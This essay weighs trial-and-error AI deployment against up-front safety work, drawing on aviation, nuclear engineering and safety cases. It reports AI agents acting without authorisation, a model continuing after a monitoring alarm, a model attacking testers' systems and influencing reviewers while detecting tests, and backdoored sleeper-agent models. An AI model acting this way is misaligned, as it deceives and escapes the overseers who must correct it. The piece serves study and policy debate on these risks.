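Otto Lilienthal made many successful glider flights before he lost control of one and died. The Wright brothers therefore worked on control for years before they added an engine. They flew gliders like kites from the ground, then rode them low over soft sand, and they built a wind tunnel to measure the forces on small wings. By their first powered flight in 1903, they had learned most of what they needed from tests in which a failure did little harm. Samuel Langley, who had more money and a head start, concentrated on power, and his aircraft crashed into the water.

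So the Wrights' success supports experimenting in general more than releasing a product and seeing what goes wrong. Even with their care, Orville crashed during a demonstration in 1908, killing his passenger, Thomas Selfridge. Commercial aviation took decades to become as safe as it is now, and it could improve because other people were still alive to investigate each crash.

AI companies may not have decades to learn from their failures. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a rather dramatic Chinese account of an argument among AI researchers in October 2026, reports that Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who works at OpenAI, compared AI's progress over a few years to aviation going straight from the Wright brothers to carrying billions of people. The aviation industry learned its safety lessons painfully but slowly, and he thought AI developers did not have that much time. Unlike aeroplanes, AI models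 may also perform better when they detect that they are being tested.

### Robinson's argument from growing failures

Barak was responding to David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. Robinson had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. On 3 October 2026 he explained his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic. Reuters quoted from his conclusion in the headline of *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

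Robinson argues that fixing problems after they appear "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He adds that the failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable. His argument also requires that a failure could eventually be too big to correct. To support this, according to 华尔街见闻, Robinson cited Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano had warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future.

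The first claim is hard to dispute, since a company that waits for problems will have some. The second is less certain, because safeguards improve too. Suppose that each year failures become half as frequent but the average failure does three times as much damage. Total damage then grows by half each year and is about five times as high after four years. If the damage from the average failure only doubles each year, total damage stays the same, but after four years the average failure is still 16 times as large. That would be very bad unless people can repair failures of any size.

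Events at OpenAI that summer gave Robinson plenty of evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, the company kept finding more unauthorised activity by its agents. 华尔街见闻 reports that in a later incident the monitoring system raised an alarm, but the model kept going until someone manually ended the training run two and a half hours later. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records for other cases. OpenAI was not noticing its failures quickly enough to rely on correcting them.

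The attack on Hugging Face also happened during a test, so holding back a product would not have prevented it. Once an agent can reach the internet, an experiment can cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. This is a real objection to some experiments, but it calls for better isolation rather than fewer tests. The Wrights similarly made their test flights safer by flying over sand.

### Nuclear plants as a model

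Robinson wanted AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. He also wanted companies to have a new science for ensuring that models make safe choices when nobody is watching before they built much more capable systems. He doubted that OpenAI would make these changes on its own, because he and his colleagues had been too busy "sprinting" to consider them.

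OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". He said it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also promised tighter security in test environments, more work with outside evaluators and earlier detection of worrying behaviour.

The reply has some substance, since OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra days earlier. But a company must know the limit of what it can safely manage to keep its models within it, and Robinson had called the industry's measures of alignment "coarse". Most of the promised changes also seem to respond to the summer's failures, which is the approach he criticised.

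Other people who knew the company well disagreed about its record. Joshua Achiam, who had spent almost nine years at OpenAI, said Robinson's central criticism was right, because practices that had been good enough a year earlier no longer prevented serious accidents. Miles Brundage thought iterative deployment might have made sense in the GPT-3 era. A popular commentator known as roon told him not to regret it and called it a huge success. They could all be right, since iterative deployment could have worked well for years and then stopped working.

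Robinson may be too optimistic about how much other industries can teach. He wrote that "AI companies don't know how – but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). The essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* suggests that nobody knows how to do the hardest part. Its author is a physicist whose former colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor package for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what each part should do and in which conditions. They had detailed models of how it worked, and they designed tests whose measurements they could compare with the models' predictions. A part that passed a test but gave unexpected readings would still have worried them.

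Nobody can write that kind of specification for an AI that founds and runs a company, because much of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. Nuclear engineers could still help with the systems around a model. Reactors shut down automatically when instruments detect certain dangerous conditions, and a company could make a training run stop when an alarm goes off. But those engineers can't reliably predict how the model will behave in a situation it has never faced, and the new science that Robinson asked for would have to make that possible.

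### The first system that could overpower its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make a more radical argument. It has four premises:

1. A sufficiently capable AI could take control from people permanently.
2. Until such an AI exists, all the evidence about how AIs behave comes from systems that couldn't do this.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the new one, because it works differently or because it has a reason to behave well until it can win.
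4. If the methods fail, nobody will be in a position to correct them.

Developers would therefore have to succeed the first time, using evidence from systems that differ from the new one in the respect that matters most. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can do this safely with anything like current methods, however careful they are. Robinson thinks AI companies should be run more like nuclear plants, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, even a company run that way should not build such a system.

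Passing more tests reduces only part of the risk. Suppose a safety method has worked on 100 weaker systems without a failure. If the next system is similar, the chance of failure is probably below 3%. But suppose there is also a 20% chance that the next system differs in a way that makes the earlier results irrelevant, and that the method would then fail half the time. That adds ten percentage points to the risk. Another 10,000 successes with weaker systems would remove almost all of the 3% but none of the ten points.

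Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with the standards of other fields in *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, on their book's website. NASA requires that a crewed launch have at most a 1-in-270 chance of killing the crew. To meet that limit in the example above, developers would have to reduce the 20% to less than 1%. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists feared that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in a million. Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. That is at least 27 times NASA's limit, although his figure is a personal guess about AI as a whole and isn't comparable with an engineer's estimate for one rocket.

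One common reply is that AI improves gradually, so companies will see problems while they are still small. The essay on high-reliability engineering answers with the same example of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as large, and then one a fifth as large, doesn't make the full-size bomb safe. This answer is convincing only if small failures give no warning of the large one. That is true of the bomb, which either ignites the atmosphere or doesn't, but it may not be true of AI, because an AI that wanted more freedom might try for it clumsily before it could succeed.

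The events of 2026 give some support to this hope, because models misbehaved while people could still stop them, but the evidence is hard to interpret. According to 华尔街见闻, GPT-6 Astra launched an unauthorised attack during a cybersecurity evaluation by British government testers. It developed and tested attack tools in 38.8% of tests and tried to influence human reviewers in 24.6%. While doing this, Astra often reasoned that its surroundings were simulated. It may have misbehaved only because it thought nothing was at stake, or it may do the same in real systems. We also can't tell from visible misbehaviour by today's models whether a more capable one would hide it.

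Yudkowsky had already attacked simple extrapolation in *"Empiricism!" as Anti-Epistemology* (2024). In the essay, a fictional spokesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that every past investor has made a large profit. When someone asks how the scheme can keep paying, he dismisses the question as theory and tells people to trust the evidence. But the scheme pays old investors with new investors' money, so its record of payments doesn't help predict when it will collapse.

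This is a good argument against trusting a record without asking what produced it, but a weaker one against experiments, because an investor who demands to see the accounts is also asking for evidence, and better evidence than the record. Theories need evidence too, and good results can't count against a theory that predicts good behaviour until the moment of disaster. To test that theory, researchers have to look at something other than behaviour, such as the patterns inside a model that distinguish tests from real use.

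### Who has to produce the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that demanding strong evidence of harm before governments act can favour delay. AI companies control access to their models and to much of the information about what goes wrong, so if regulators can't act without proof, the companies they would regulate largely decide what can be proved. The paper compares this with earlier debates over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries used calls for more evidence to put off regulation.

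Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a danger that would lead to $100 million of restrictions. If restrictions apply only when a danger is proven, running the test costs the company $21 million on average, and skipping it costs nothing. If the company can't release the model until it has run the test, it has a good reason to run it, because skipping it means giving up the product.

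In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that rules should draw on a scientific understanding of AI's risks. This is sensible because rules based on guesses can target the wrong danger and stay in force for years. Experts can fear something that turns out to be harmless, as happened with GPT-2. But Bommasani and colleagues also want policy to help produce evidence, for example by making companies more transparent and protecting outside researchers who test models.

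The two papers therefore agree on a lot, including that governments should make companies reveal more. They differ mainly on what to do in the meantime. Waiting for evidence is reasonable when harm builds up slowly and people can reverse it, but the first conclusive evidence of an irreversible harm may be the harm itself. Companies face the same choice internally, as in the dispute Fortune reported between Brundage and OpenAI over the burden of proof.

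### Learning without waiting for a disaster

Robinson and Casper both object to waiting for real failures and want more research before they happen. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that any test on a weaker system can be enough, so a good reply to Robinson or Casper may not answer this doubt.

Researchers can create failures on purpose in a model too weak to do serious harm, as Anthropic did when it studied reward hacking. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. The experiment showed, without harming any customers, that a model can pass its safety checks and still behave badly later.

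Such experiments address Robinson's concern fairly well, because they let companies learn from failures before they happen in the real world, but they only partly address Yudkowsky and Soares's. Because the researchers introduced the flaw, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce one. The models were also far too weak to take over anything. The Wrights could use measurements from small wings because they knew how lift changes with size: at the same speed and angle, a wing with 100 times the area produces roughly 100 times the lift. AI researchers have a comparable rule for pretraining loss but not for deception, and Anthropic has conceded that good results on today's models may offer little reassurance.

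Companies can also write safety cases, the structured arguments that Google DeepMind's framework requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. Other dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, already use them. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues describe four arguments a developer could make: that an AI system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that other AI systems that have proved credible judge it safe. As models improve, companies can no longer argue that they are unable to cause a catastrophe and have to rely on the other arguments, which are much harder to support.

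A safety case answers Robinson's objection if the company has to finish it before release, because the company then can't wait to see what breaks. It also helps with Casper's objection, because the company has to produce evidence. As an answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, it is only as good as that evidence. An argument that a model is trustworthy depends heavily on tests. According to 华尔街见闻, the evaluation group Apollo found that Astra's good behaviour couldn't establish whether the model was aligned, because it recognised tests too often and the time for testing was too short.

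Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, but the official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people responsible had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They relied on that record instead of the analysis that was supposed to test whether the aircraft was safe. An AI company with several successful launches could easily make the same mistake, especially if the people who review its safety case can't reject it.

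The remaining option is to act on dangers that tests can't rule out, as Anthropic did when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4. This is a good answer to Casper's objection, because not knowing whether a model is dangerous no longer counts in favour of releasing it. It also comes closest to answering Yudkowsky and Soares, since the company only has to admit that it can't predict how the first dangerous system will behave.

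But Anthropic had safeguards ready for Opus 4. Under the same rule, the company must not build a model that no known safeguard would contain. A company can avoid this by deciding a danger is too unlikely to count, so the rule needs a stated probability. At NASA's limit, a developer who shared Amodei's estimate and attributed even a twentieth of the risk to its own next model would have to stop. Its leaders could reply that competitors would continue and most of the danger would remain. That is a reasonable objection to one company stopping alone, and it supports Robinson's view that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside.
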